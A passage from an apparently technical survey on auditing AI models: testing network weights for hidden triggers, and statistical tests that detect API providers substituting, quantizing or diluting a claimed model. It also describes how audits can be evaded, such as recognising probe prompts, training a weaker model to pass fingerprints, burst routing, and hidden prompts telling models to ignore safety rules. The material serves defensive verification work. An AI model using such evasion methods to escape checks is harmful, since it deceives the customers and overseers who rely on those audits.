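The bound is still small compared with the roughly N² weights in these networks. It applies to a verifier who reads single weights and bits, whereas one who could run the network on whole inputs from the distribution would see the wrong answer almost immediately. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) describes earlier work on distribution-free testers for many classes of functions, including low-degree polynomials and monotone functions, in the usual setting where the tester queries a function's values.

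The tester above sometimes rejects a network that does always answer 0. In a third negative result, Czumaj and Sohler show that a tester that never makes this error must read a number of weights proportional to m. No matter which m/4 weights the verifier has read, the others could have values that make the network always answer 0, so the verifier cannot yet rule out the claim. A rejection after only a few reads is statistical evidence against the prover, but it does not provide an input that the full network is known to get wrong.

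### Close to a network with the property

If the tester accepts, the verifier learns only that the network is probably close to one that always outputs 0. The network itself can still output 1 on almost every input. For example, suppose one hidden unit has incoming weights of 1 and an output weight of 1, and every other weight in the network is 0. This network outputs 1 on every input except all zeros. Changing that output weight to 0 would make the network always output 0, so the original counts as close when ε is at least 1/m. The tester will accept it even if the sample includes that hidden unit, because the unit's contribution is smaller than the margin subtracted in step 3.

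Czumaj and Sohler also prove that, provided ε and η are not too small, every network of their basic kind is close either to the constant 0 or to the function that outputs 1 on every input except all zeros. For a random input, the total is usually close to its average, and changing a small share of the weights can shift that average a lot. With 10,000 input bits, at least a few dozen hidden units and η = 1%, any such network can be made to match one of these two functions on 99% of inputs by changing less than 5% of its weights. Any property that both functions have therefore has a useless tester that accepts every network without reading any weights. One such property is monotonicity, which means that switching an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0.

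*Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing* (Goldreich, 2016) gives a simpler case of the same problem, which is checking whether a string has an even number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so an exact check has to read every bit. But every string is within one bit of having an even number of ones, so a tester can accept them all.

Goldreich lists several situations in which closeness is good enough. One is when objects are in practice either perfect or very bad, but a dishonest developer can choose a network that is neither. Another is when a nearly correct object is almost as useful as a correct one. This may be true of a corrupted photograph, but it can be completely false of a function encoded in weights, as the network with one active unit shows. A tester can also serve as a fast first screen before an exact check, which is the most plausible use here,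 although the exact check is NP-hard for these networks. To hide a trigger, a developer would need to change the weights little enough to pass the screen, and deciding exactly whether a trigger exists is a similarly hard problem.

### Tolerating small deviations

Standard testers also have the opposite weakness, because they may reject an almost perfect object. Ron's example is a sorted list with its largest value moved to the middle. Moving that value back would sort the list, so its distance from sorted is only one divided by its length, but the binary search fails for half of the positions. An honest developer whose network gives a few wrong answers because of rounding might fail this kind of test.

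*Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation* (Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld, 2004) introduced tolerant testers, which use two thresholds, ε₁ and ε₂. With high probability, a tolerant tester must accept anything within ε₁ of the property and reject anything more than ε₂ away. If it works for every pair of thresholds, the verifier can also use it to estimate the distance to the property. The verifier starts with thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3, discards the third of the range that the result rules out, and repeats the process on the remaining range.

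A tester can tolerate small deviations without being designed to. If each of its q reads is equally likely to fall anywhere, an object with far fewer than one bad entry in q will usually pass, because the tester is unlikely to read a bad entry. The linearity test needs only about 1/ε reads, so it tolerates deviations up to a constant fraction of ε. This built-in tolerance is smaller for testers that need more reads.

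Fully tolerant testing can require many more reads. In *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, Fischer and Fortnow (2006) constructed properties that a standard tester can check with a constant number of reads but a tolerant tester cannot. According to Ron, later work found properties of strings for which a tolerant tester needs a number of reads almost proportional to the string's length.

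Czumaj and Sohler's network testers are guaranteed to accept a network only if it computes the target function exactly. A tolerant tester would not reject honest developers' networks over small deviations, and it would let a verifier estimate how many weights would have to change for a network to have the claimed property. But if it measured distance the same way, it would have to accept the network with one active unit whenever ε₁ was at least 1/m.

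## Telling from outputs whether a served model is the claimed one

A customer who sees only an API's answers must use them to judge whether the provider runs the model it advertises. If the developer has published the model's weights, a verifier can run a trusted copy, called the reference model, and compare its answers with the API's. If the weights are not public and the provider is a reseller, the developer's own API can serve as the reference.

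A single answer rarely shows whether the served model is the claimed one, because models normally sample each token at random, and almost any text could have come from either the claimed model or a substitute. A verifier who knows the sampling seed can compare answers token by token. Without the seed, the verifier has to compare P, the probability distribution of the reference model's answers to a set of prompts, with Q, the distribution of the endpoint's answers to the same prompts.

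### The worst case

Total variation distance is the usual measure of how far apart P and Q are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that P and Q give to each possible answer. If the reference model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and the endpoint gives each answer half the time, the distance is 0.2. *Test without Trust* (2018) uses an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of answers.

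The distance is also the smallest share of the endpoint's answers that one would have to replace to turn Q into P, so it corresponds to the deviating fraction ε. But the detection bound of about ln(1/δ)/ε checks does not apply, because the verifier cannot tell by looking at an answer whether it would need replacing.

In identity testing, the verifier knows P completely but can only sample from Q. It must accept if Q equals P and reject if Q is more than ε away. With k possible answers, the worst case requires on the order of √k/ε² samples, according to *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (2015), and reducing the error probability to δ multiplies this number by at most about ln(1/δ).

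The square root comes from the birthday problem. Suppose the reference model spreads its answers evenly over k texts, while the endpoint spreads its answers evenly over a randomly chosen half of them. The distance is 1/2, which is large. But the verifier does not know which half the endpoint uses, so its only clue is that the endpoint's answers repeat twice as often. It will probably see no repeats until it has collected around √k answers.

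If the verifier knows both distributions only through samples, it needs even more of them. Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013) proved in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* that the number of samples grows as the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε².

The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10^255 possible 50-token answers. Even the smaller bound is about 10^128 samples.

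### Why practical tests need far fewer samples

Real answers occupy a tiny part of that space because a language model gives most of the probability at each position to a few tokens. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models one-word tasks such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". A model's most common answer typically made up 71% of its replies. The median entropy was one bit, the same as for a fair coin flip, whereas a uniform choice among 100 numbers would have 6.6 bits.

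The worst case also involves unusual pairs of distributions. In the hard examples of *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010), P and Q agree exactly on the likely outcomes and differ only on the unlikely ones. A provider that rounds the weights or substitutes a smaller model has no reason to limit the changes to unlikely outcomes, and will usually change the probabilities of common answers too. A practical test can concentrate on changes to common answers, but it is then no longer guaranteed to catch every Q that is ε away, including one designed to pass.

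### The kernel test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test of this kind from a measure of how similar two answers are, called a kernel. Their preferred measure, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The verifier collects answers from both models and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and an endpoint answer).

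In the one-word example above, two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two endpoint answers match with probability 0.5, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.5. The MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. It would be zero if the two distributions were equal.

An MMD estimated from finite samples is rarely exactly zero, even when both samples come from the same model, so the verifier needs to know how large it gets by chance. The verifier can draw both samples from the reference model, compute the MMD, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these repetitions in which the MMD is at least as large as the one observed for the endpoint. The permutation test takes less computation. It pools the collected answers, shuffles them into two new groups many times, and recomputes the MMD for each shuffle. If the verifier rejects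 only when the p-value is below 5%, the false-alarm rate α is at most about 5%.

A stricter kernel would count two answers as similar only if they were identical. With enough samples it would detect any difference between P and Q, but two long answers are almost never identical (the birthday problem again). The Hamming kernel gives partial credit for matching tokens at the same position, so every pair provides information. But it compares token frequencies only one position at a time. If one model answers "red apple" or "green pear" with equal probability, and another answers "red pear" or "green apple" with equal probability, the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer.

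Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text for 50 tokens, with an average of 10 samples per snippet. The served models were either quantized or watermarked. In a watermarked model, the provider has biased the choice of tokens so that it can recognise the text later. The test's median power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists, was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always detected when a different model had been substituted, except between some members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

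They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These figures describe the market as it was two years ago, and one of the nine providers withdrew its endpoints in August 2024.

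### Ranking one answer among a hundred

The kernel test sends each prompt several times, which a provider might notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed an alternative that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and can use ordinary user questions:

1. Get one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the reference model.
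2. For each token of each answer, look up its rank in the reference model's list of next tokens, from most to least probable. An answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
3. Find what fraction of the 100 reference answers score below the endpoint's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Repeat for 100 different prompts, and test whether the resulting fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

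If the endpoint runs the reference model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere among the 100. If the endpoint's model more often chooses tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, the fractions cluster near 1. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the fractions depart from an even spread.

The test needs the reference model's token probabilities, so it works mainly for models with published weights. It also reduces each answer to a single score, and two different distributions of answers can produce the same distribution of scores.

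The rank test had higher average power than the kernel test at detecting 4-bit versions of three models, given the same number of API answers. The average covers providers that diverted anywhere from none to all of their traffic. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The rank test's average power on those versions was 4.9%, about the same as rejecting at random 5% of the time.

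### One output token with its probabilities

Both tests use prompts chosen for realism or variety. The verifier can do much less testing by choosing prompts, or kinds of output, that are highly sensitive to a change in the model.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and request one output token along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The log-probabilities give up to 20 values from the model's output distribution, whereas a sampled token is one draw from it. These values vary slightly between identical requests because of the rounding effects described earlier. The method therefore averages each token's log-probability over 10 requests, compares the averages from two occasions, and uses a permutation test to decide whether the difference is larger than the usual variation.

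Training and pruning usually change weights throughout a model, which affects its response to almost any prompt, even "x". In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. They could also reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the kernel test could do so only when half of the weights were removed. All the methods performed poorly on small amounts of LoRA fine-tuning, a technique that needs fewer computing resources and changed the weights thousands of times less per step.

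One measure of a test's accuracy is the chance that it gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing would achieve 0.5, while log-probability tracking reached 0.915 and the kernel test reached 0.670. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost 14 cents with log-probability tracking and $146 with the kernel test.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to dozens of providers, returned log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, from OpenRouter and elsewhere, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or only its software or hardware. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and two did not reply.

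Monitoring also compares an endpoint only with its own past, so a provider that has served the wrong model from the first day will pass.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieve similar sensitivity without log-probabilities by using the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. The model gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by g, the higher-scoring token is e^(g/T) times as likely as the other.

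Suppose two tokens tie for the highest score, and a small change to the model moves their scores apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities go from 50% each to 50.25% and 49.75%, and a verifier would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, one token becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, and a few samples are enough. Without a tie, a low temperature makes a small change harder to detect, because the model gives the same token every time and the change leaves that token in first place.

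Exact ties are common in practice because of limited precision and fluctuations in the computation, though they would almost never happen if scores were real numbers. To find ties, the verifier sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs. Trying up to 2,000 prompts, they found at least one border input for 76% of 131 commercial endpoints without having to pay for reasoning tokens.

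In the simplest test, the verifier records the answers to a border input, asks again later, and rejects the model if a token appears in only one of the two sets. With two tied tokens and 50 recorded answers, this will almost certainly catch a model that now always gives one of them. But if the verifier asks only three times later, an unchanged model has a 1/4 chance of giving the same token each time, which causes a false alarm. The practical version therefore collects three new answers to each of five border inputs and averages the total variation distance between the old and new answers.

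On altered versions of nine models, these 15 output tokens gave an accuracy of 0.9 on the same scale as before. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year, while the kernel test at temperature 0 cost $67 to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

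### One-word answers

Border inputs are specific to one model and depend on tiny details of its scores. Everyday questions with one-word answers are less sensitive to small changes, but can help identify which model is behind an endpoint. When Bruckner asked models for a "random" number, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

Bruckner used ten tasks in four languages, usually with 30 answers to each. To test a claimed identity, the verifier compares the endpoint's answer frequencies with the reference model's and rejects the claim if the average distance exceeds a threshold. When the threshold is set so that the false-alarm and miss rates are equal, both are 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, or about 120 one-token requests.

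Those error rates come from splitting one set of answers for each model in half, and comparisons between providers are less reliable. For 10 of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, the distance between the two was greater than the smallest 5% of distances between different models. Bruckner points out that updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could explain this.

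Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, instead tries to identify which of 94 known models is behind an endpoint. The 96 available questions include "Name a smell" and "Name a poet", and each model's profile records how often it gave each answer. For each model, Parikh multiplies the recorded frequencies of the endpoint's answers, with a small allowance for answers the model never gave, and picks the model with the largest product. Unusual answers help most in telling models apart. For example, a model that names "petrichor" as a smell when most others name "lavender" tends to do so again.

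| Questions, asked once each | Correct model among 94 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% |
| 10 | 54.5% |
| 20 | 78.2% |
| 40 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.4% |

A random guess would be right 1.1% of the time. Choosing informative questions also helps. With two answers to each question, the ten most informative questions identified 81% of models, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones.

In October 2026, Parikh applied the method to 96 OpenRouter endpoints for 13 models, for $7.20 in total, and 92 matched the advertised model. One of the four exceptions, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, gave answers that matched Google's Gemma 4 31B, while Maverick ranked 91st out of 94 as a match. Two of its three replies also identified the model as Gemma 4, and its billed token counts were exactly those Gemma 4 would produce. The provider insisted that it was serving Meta's official release, but the endpoint disappeared from OpenRouter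 within a week. Another exception, Kimi K2.5, behaved like the genuine model with its reasoning mode switched off, and the other two remain unexplained.

A match means only that the claimed model is the closest of the 94. The method assigns a model outside the list to its nearest relative, and an altered version of the claimed model may still match. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model. Of the 22 endpoints that differed significantly, 18 still matched the claimed model.

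### What a result establishes

A verifier might want to conclude that the endpoint's outputs differ from the reference model's, that they do not differ on the tested prompts, or that the endpoint runs the same weights. Only the first conclusion has a controlled error rate. If the endpoint and the reference model have the same output distribution, a permutation test at the 5% level wrongly reports a difference at most about 5% of the time, whatever that distribution is. This assumes independent answers and a single test. A verifier who tests 96 honest endpoints at that level should expect about five false alarms, which is why Parikh corrected the comparison between providers for the number of endpoints.

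If the test finds no difference, the strength of the evidence depends on the miss rate, which varies with the change the provider might have made. Passing the kernel test is good evidence against substitution of an unrelated model, some evidence against 4-bit quantization, and almost none against 8-bit quantization of the two models on which Zhu and colleagues found both tests powerless. A verifier can make the result more informative by running the same test on known substitutes and reporting how often it detected each one. The test in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) returns "SAME" or "DIFFERENT", where "SAME" means only that the audit did not find enough discrepancies.

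No number of samples can establish that the weights are the same. Unlimited answers to 25 prompts would determine Q on those prompts and leave every other prompt untested, including any trigger that makes the model behave differently. Different weights can also compute the same function, and a provider that recognises the test prompts can send them to the genuine model.

### Differences that leave the weights unchanged

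Even a test with a perfectly controlled false-alarm rate can accuse an honest provider of substitution, because that rate only covers cases where the provider's outputs have the same distribution as the reference model's. A provider serving the claimed weights can change the distribution by adding a system prompt, changing the temperature, restricting which tokens can be sampled, or turning reasoning off. In the 2024 audit, Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference model's, which a lower temperature could explain.

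Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured the problem by adding three system prompts to five models without touching their weights. Every rejection was therefore a false accusation of substitution:

| Added system prompt | Kernel test | Rank test | Tool-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
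| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Such changes are common. Wang and colleagues compared token counts at 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% deviated from the model's official chat template, the fixed text that serving software wraps around a user's message. Even a missing space can affect the test result. Zhu and colleagues found that one service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The kernel test rejected that endpoint every time, but only 21% of the time after they restored the space.

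The last column of the table shows Wang and colleagues' own test, which compares models by the tools they pick and ignores the wording of their answers. Each model chooses among several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs. With 20 such choices, each sampled 50 times, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models.

Fang and colleagues ask questions about obscure numerical facts that the reference model answers consistently, including some it consistently gets wrong. They first measure how often the reference model disagrees with its own earlier answers, then reject an endpoint only if it disagrees with those answers significantly more often. In 30 trials on genuine models with various system prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents, their test raised no false alarms and the kernel test raised 29. Both tests caught all 60 substitutions.

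These tests suit a claim about which model the provider runs, and the more sensitive tests suit a claim that the service behaves exactly like the reference. An added system prompt can be harmful. For example, Zhu and colleagues tried hidden prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, and a verifier would want a test to flag those.

Billing records can help show whether an added prompt explains a mismatch, because providers usually charge for the text they add. In Parikh's audit, the Kimi K2.5 endpoint charged for 19 more input tokens than other providers did for the same message. When Parikh supplied a system prompt, the surplus fell to one token, which suggests that the provider had been adding a default prompt. The endpoint's answers still did not match the claimed model, so the added prompt could not explain the mismatch. A bill with no surplus is weaker evidence, because a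 provider may add text without charging for it. Through OpenRouter, GPT-5 gave the current date although the bill covered only the 11 tokens of the question.

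## Detecting a substitute that answers only some requests

A provider can also send only some of its customers' requests to a cheaper model, a practice called dilution. Dilution saves less money than full substitution, but it is harder to detect because most of the answers a verifier collects are genuine. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) works out how many queries a verifier needs and introduces IRIS, an audit that estimates the share of diverted requests.

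Suppose the provider diverts each request with probability ε, independently of the others. If P is the distribution of the claimed model's answers to a prompt, and R is the distribution of the cheaper model's answers, then the endpoint's answers follow the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

ε is 0 for an honest provider and 1 for full substitution. The total variation distance between P and Q is ε times the distance between P and R. If the substitute answers 5% of requests, the distance between P and Q is at most 0.05, even if the two models never give the same answer. The number of queries the verifier needs depends mainly on how much the two models' answers overlap.

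### Answers that only the substitute gives

Suppose there are answers that the cheaper model gives with probability q and the claimed model almost never gives. Zhang, Zhang and Qin call such an answer a tell. Each query to the diluted endpoint produces a tell with probability at least εq, so the basic detection bound applies with εq in place of ε. To keep the miss rate at or below δ, it is enough to make

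n = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

queries. For ε = 5%, q = 0.8 and a miss rate of 5%, it comes to 75 queries, and halving ε doubles the number.

The verifier rejects the provider after a single tell, so tells must be very rare under the claimed model. If the claimed model produces a tell with probability p₀ per query, an honest endpoint produces at least one in n queries with probability at most np₀. The false alarm rate over 75 queries therefore stays within 5% if p₀ is at most 0.05/75, or 1 in 1,500.

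The verifier also needs evidence that tells are this rare. By the detection bound, showing with 95% confidence that p₀ is below 1 in 1,500 takes about 4,500 reference answers with no tells. The verifier can collect these answers from the trusted copy before the audit and reuse them for other endpoints.

### Answers that both models give

Now suppose the prompt asks for a coin flip. The claimed model answers "heads" half the time, and the cheaper model always answers "heads". No single answer shows that the cheaper model wrote it. If the cheaper model answers 5% of requests, the share of heads rises only from 50% to 52.5%, and the verifier has to distinguish this excess from chance.

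The relevant measure of the difference between the models is the chi-squared distance,

χ² = sum over all answers y of (R(y) − P(y))² / P(y),

which is 1 in the coin example. To detect the excess, the verifier can give each answer the score R(y)/P(y) − 1, which is positive for answers that are more typical of the cheaper model. At an honest endpoint the scores have mean 0 and variance χ². At a diluted endpoint their mean is εχ², with about the same variance if ε is small. The average of n scores has a standard deviation of about √(χ²/n). For false-alarm and miss rates of 5% each, the two means have to be 3.29 standard deviations apart, so

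n ≈ 3.29² / (ε²χ²) ≈ 10.8 / (ε²χ²).

For ε = 5% and χ² = 1, this gives about 4,330 queries, compared with 75 in the earlier example. Halving ε now quadruples the number. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also prove that any test needs on the order of 1/ε² queries if the two models' answers are similar enough.

Real pairs of models can fall between these cases. A stricter definition of a tell lowers p₀, but usually lowers q as well. If q hardly falls, the number of checks needed stays close to 1/ε. This cannot hold for arbitrarily small ε, because a model sampling at an ordinary temperature gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability.

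### How IRIS works

IRIS asks for random output, such as a coin flip, a number from 1 to 100, or a string of eight digits. As in Bruckner's one-word tests, each model has its own habits when asked for something random, so these prompts tend to produce tells. To check for dilution, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Send several such prompts, about 100 times each, to the reference model and to a set of candidate substitutes.
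2. Train a classifier to recognise which model wrote an answer, from features such as how often each digit occurs and which digits follow one another. An answer gets a high score if the classifier considers the claimed model an unlikely source.
3. Choose a score above which an answer counts as a tell. On answers kept out of the training, measure how often the claimed model (p₀) and each candidate (q) exceed it.
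4. For each prompt, calculate how many queries would detect a chosen ε at the desired error rates. Pick the cheapest prompt, and fix the number of queries and the number of tells that will lead to rejection.
5. Send that prompt to the endpoint the planned number of times and count the tells.

For full substitution, the verifier sets the budget with a small pilot. It measures how quickly errors fall as it averages the scores of one to four answers, then extrapolates to more answers. In either case, it fixes the budget before contacting the endpoint, so it can tell a client the audit's price in advance.

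The count also gives an estimate of ε. If f is the share of answers that are tells, then

estimated ε = (f − p₀) / (q − p₀).

For example, if p₀ is 5%, q is 60% and 16% of the answers are tells, the estimate is 20%. If the substitute is not among the candidates, the verifier does not know q, but setting q to 1 gives a lower bound, about 12% in this example.

### What the tests found

Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated diluting providers by mixing real answers from 17 models available through OpenRouter. These models form 272 ordered pairs of a claimed model and a substitute. They set aside 54 pairs as too similar because q exceeded p₀ by less than 15 percentage points. Some of these pairs contained closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini. In others, the claimed model's own answers were so generic that another model's answers rarely stood out.

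The table compares two results. The first, from a diagnostic, is the number of queries needed for the median pair before a diluted batch of answers looks more suspicious than an honest batch 95% of the time. The second is the average power of the full audit with 80 queries, over the 218 remaining pairs.

| Dilution ε | Queries needed in the diagnostic | Power of the 80-query audit |
|---|---|---|
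| 5% | about 64 | 11% |
| 10% | about 32 | 30% |
| 20% | about 16 | 67% |
| 30% | – | 85% |
| 40% | about 8 | – |
| 50% | – | 96% |

The audit's average false-alarm rate was 1.7%. Its power at 30% dilution fell only to 78% when the classifier had never seen the substitute model. The estimates of ε were typically off by about four percentage points.

The diagnostic needs fewer queries than the audit because it only ranks a diluted batch against an honest one. The audit has to judge a single batch at a fixed false-alarm rate, and it rejects only if the p-value is below 1%. It counts an answer as a tell if the score is higher than 95% of the claimed model's scores, so an honest endpoint produces about four tells in 80 queries, give or take two. With q = 0.8, dilution of 5% raises the expected number only from four to seven. Detecting such a small excess over the honest tells is the coin-flip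 problem again, so the number of queries needed grows as 1/ε².

Tells that are rarer in the reference model's answers would bring the number of queries needed back towards 1/ε, but 100 reference answers per prompt are far too few to show that a tell is rare. Even 1,000 reference answers without a tell justify a test of only 16 queries at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 10,000 justify 166. Zhang, Zhang and Qin collected about 3,000 answers per model for a few Qwen models and fixed the false-alarm rate in advance. The number of queries needed to detect the two substitutes they tested then grew roughly as 1/ε.

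Small calibration samples also make the audit less reliable than its averages suggest. For one pair, the false-alarm rate was 56% because the honest answers used to measure p₀ happened to contain very few tells. A stricter test that allows for this chance variation reduced the average false-alarm rate to 0.65% and the power at 30% dilution to 78%, but the worst pair still had a false-alarm rate of 39%. The planned budgets were also often too small. In a separate test, the procedure chose its own budget to detect 30% dilution 90% of the time. It used 112 queries on average, and only 17.8% of the pairs reached the target.

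These calculations also assume that the provider diverts each request independently of the others. A provider might divert them in bursts, for instance at busy times of day. In a simulation with one pair of models and 30% dilution, bursts of about 16 requests lowered the power of an 80-query audit from 100% to 77%, and the nominal 95% interval for ε contained the true value only 35% of the time. Spreading the queries over many sessions would help, because each burst would affect fewer of them.

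In a live audit of OpenRouter, Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared pairs of providers offering the same open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of the 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantization and to the low-level software that runs the models. The one pair they could not distinguish served Llama 3.3 70B at 16-bit precision. The method can therefore flag an honest provider if the reference copy uses a different precision or different software. Matching the advertised precision may not be enough to prevent this, because two providers that both advertised 8-bit versions of a Mistral model were almost perfectly distinguishable.

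### Estimating ε while the audit is running

An auditor may prefer to stop querying once the result is clear. The usual confidence intervals do not allow this, because they hold only for a number of queries fixed in advance, and checking after every answer creates many chances for the interval to miss the true value. Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, simulated audits of 300 queries in which the auditor updated IRIS's interval after each answer. A 90% interval should miss the true ε in 10% of cases, but this one excluded it at some point in up to 70% of the runs.

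Their own method keeps a running measure of the evidence against each possible value of ε, in steps of one percentage point. Every measure starts at 1. After each answer from the endpoint, the auditor updates the evidence against a candidate value in this way:

1. Simulate ten answers for that value, taking each from the cheaper model with probability ε and otherwise from the claimed model.
2. Score the real answer and the ten simulated ones by how much better the current best estimate of ε explains them than the candidate value does.
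3. Divide the real answer's score by the average of all eleven scores, and multiply the evidence by the result.

If the candidate value is correct, the real answer is another draw from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so the multiplier averages exactly 1. The evidence then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The auditor discards a value when the evidence against it reaches 10, so the correct value has at least a 90% chance of surviving the whole audit, whenever the auditor decides to stop. An inaccurate score slows the method but does not invalidate this guarantee.

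Cortinovis and colleagues tested the method with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the claimed model and the 1.7-billion-parameter version as the substitute. The median audit needed 16 queries to rule out honest service when the substitute answered 10% of requests, and 5 queries when it answered 30%. A version of IRIS's test adapted for continuous monitoring needed 73 and 21 queries. After 300 queries at the 10% level, the values of ε that had not been ruled out spanned about nine percentage points.

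This pair was easy to tell apart. When asked for eight random digits, the smaller model replied with the ten-digit string 0123456789 95% of the time, and the larger model never did in 28,000 attempts. The method also assumes that requests are routed independently. It further assumes that every answer comes from one of the two models, so it has little power to detect a third model behind the endpoint.

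### How common substitution is

The highest measured rates of substitution come from unofficial resellers, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a tool that sends an endpoint a set of chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models.

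Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but differed substantially from the official API. In two cases, a supposed GPT-5 gave answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Two endpoints sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model behaved like its cheaper non-reasoning version.

Chance errors cannot explain this many mismatches. On six endpoints the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap had a false-alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate of 5%, so 24 honest endpoints should produce about one false alarm. But four of the 11 endpoints matched a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, which does not look like an attempt to save money. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a match with a different model as evidence of substitution but not proof.

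Even endpoints that matched the advertised model sometimes performed worse than the official API. All three endpoints sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model, yet they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own API. The researchers could not establish the cause.

The three services were popular and offered many models, and the researchers do not extend the result to the other 14. The rate is probably much lower at gateways that disclose their routing, since Parikh found only four mismatches among 96 OpenRouter endpoints. Both audits gave one verdict per endpoint, so they do not show how often providers divert only some requests.

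### Probes that a provider can recognise or imitate

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, trained a weaker model to pass several fingerprint audits while remaining useful for ordinary requests. If a provider has prepared for a small, fixed and public set of questions, a match on them is therefore weak evidence that it serves the model it claims. The audit of unofficial resellers used LLMmap, which relies on published questions, so it may have missed the more careful resellers. A verifier can make imitation harder by drawing new questions from a large and varied pool and keeping them secret until it uses them.

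A provider that can recognise the test questions can send them to the genuine model instead of imitating it, and requests for random digits are easy to spot. Zhang, Zhang and Qin found that a simple text classifier recognised all 13 plainly worded requests they tried, and three of four reworded ones. When they asked for the random bits inside a made-up line of a device log, the answers passed a filter that looked for bare strings of bits, and the bits still identified the model. A provider whose software understands what a request is for could still recognise these disguised requests.

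## Re-running a sample of outputs

A provider cannot give test questions special treatment if the verifier chooses them after the provider has answered. Suppose the provider logs every request with its answer, commits to the log, and then must open entries that the verifier picks at random from this ordinary traffic. A verifier who has the model's weights can check each entry by running the model on the logged text again and comparing the results.

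Replaying an output is often three to five times as fast as generating it, according to Karvonen and colleagues. A model has to generate its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The verifier already has the whole text and can feed it through the model in a single pass, which gives the model's scores for the next token at every position. Feeding in the logged text also stops disagreements from spreading. If the verifier's model would have chosen a different tenth token, the verifier notes the mismatch and checks the eleventh token with the logged tenth token still in place.

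### Why the seed matters

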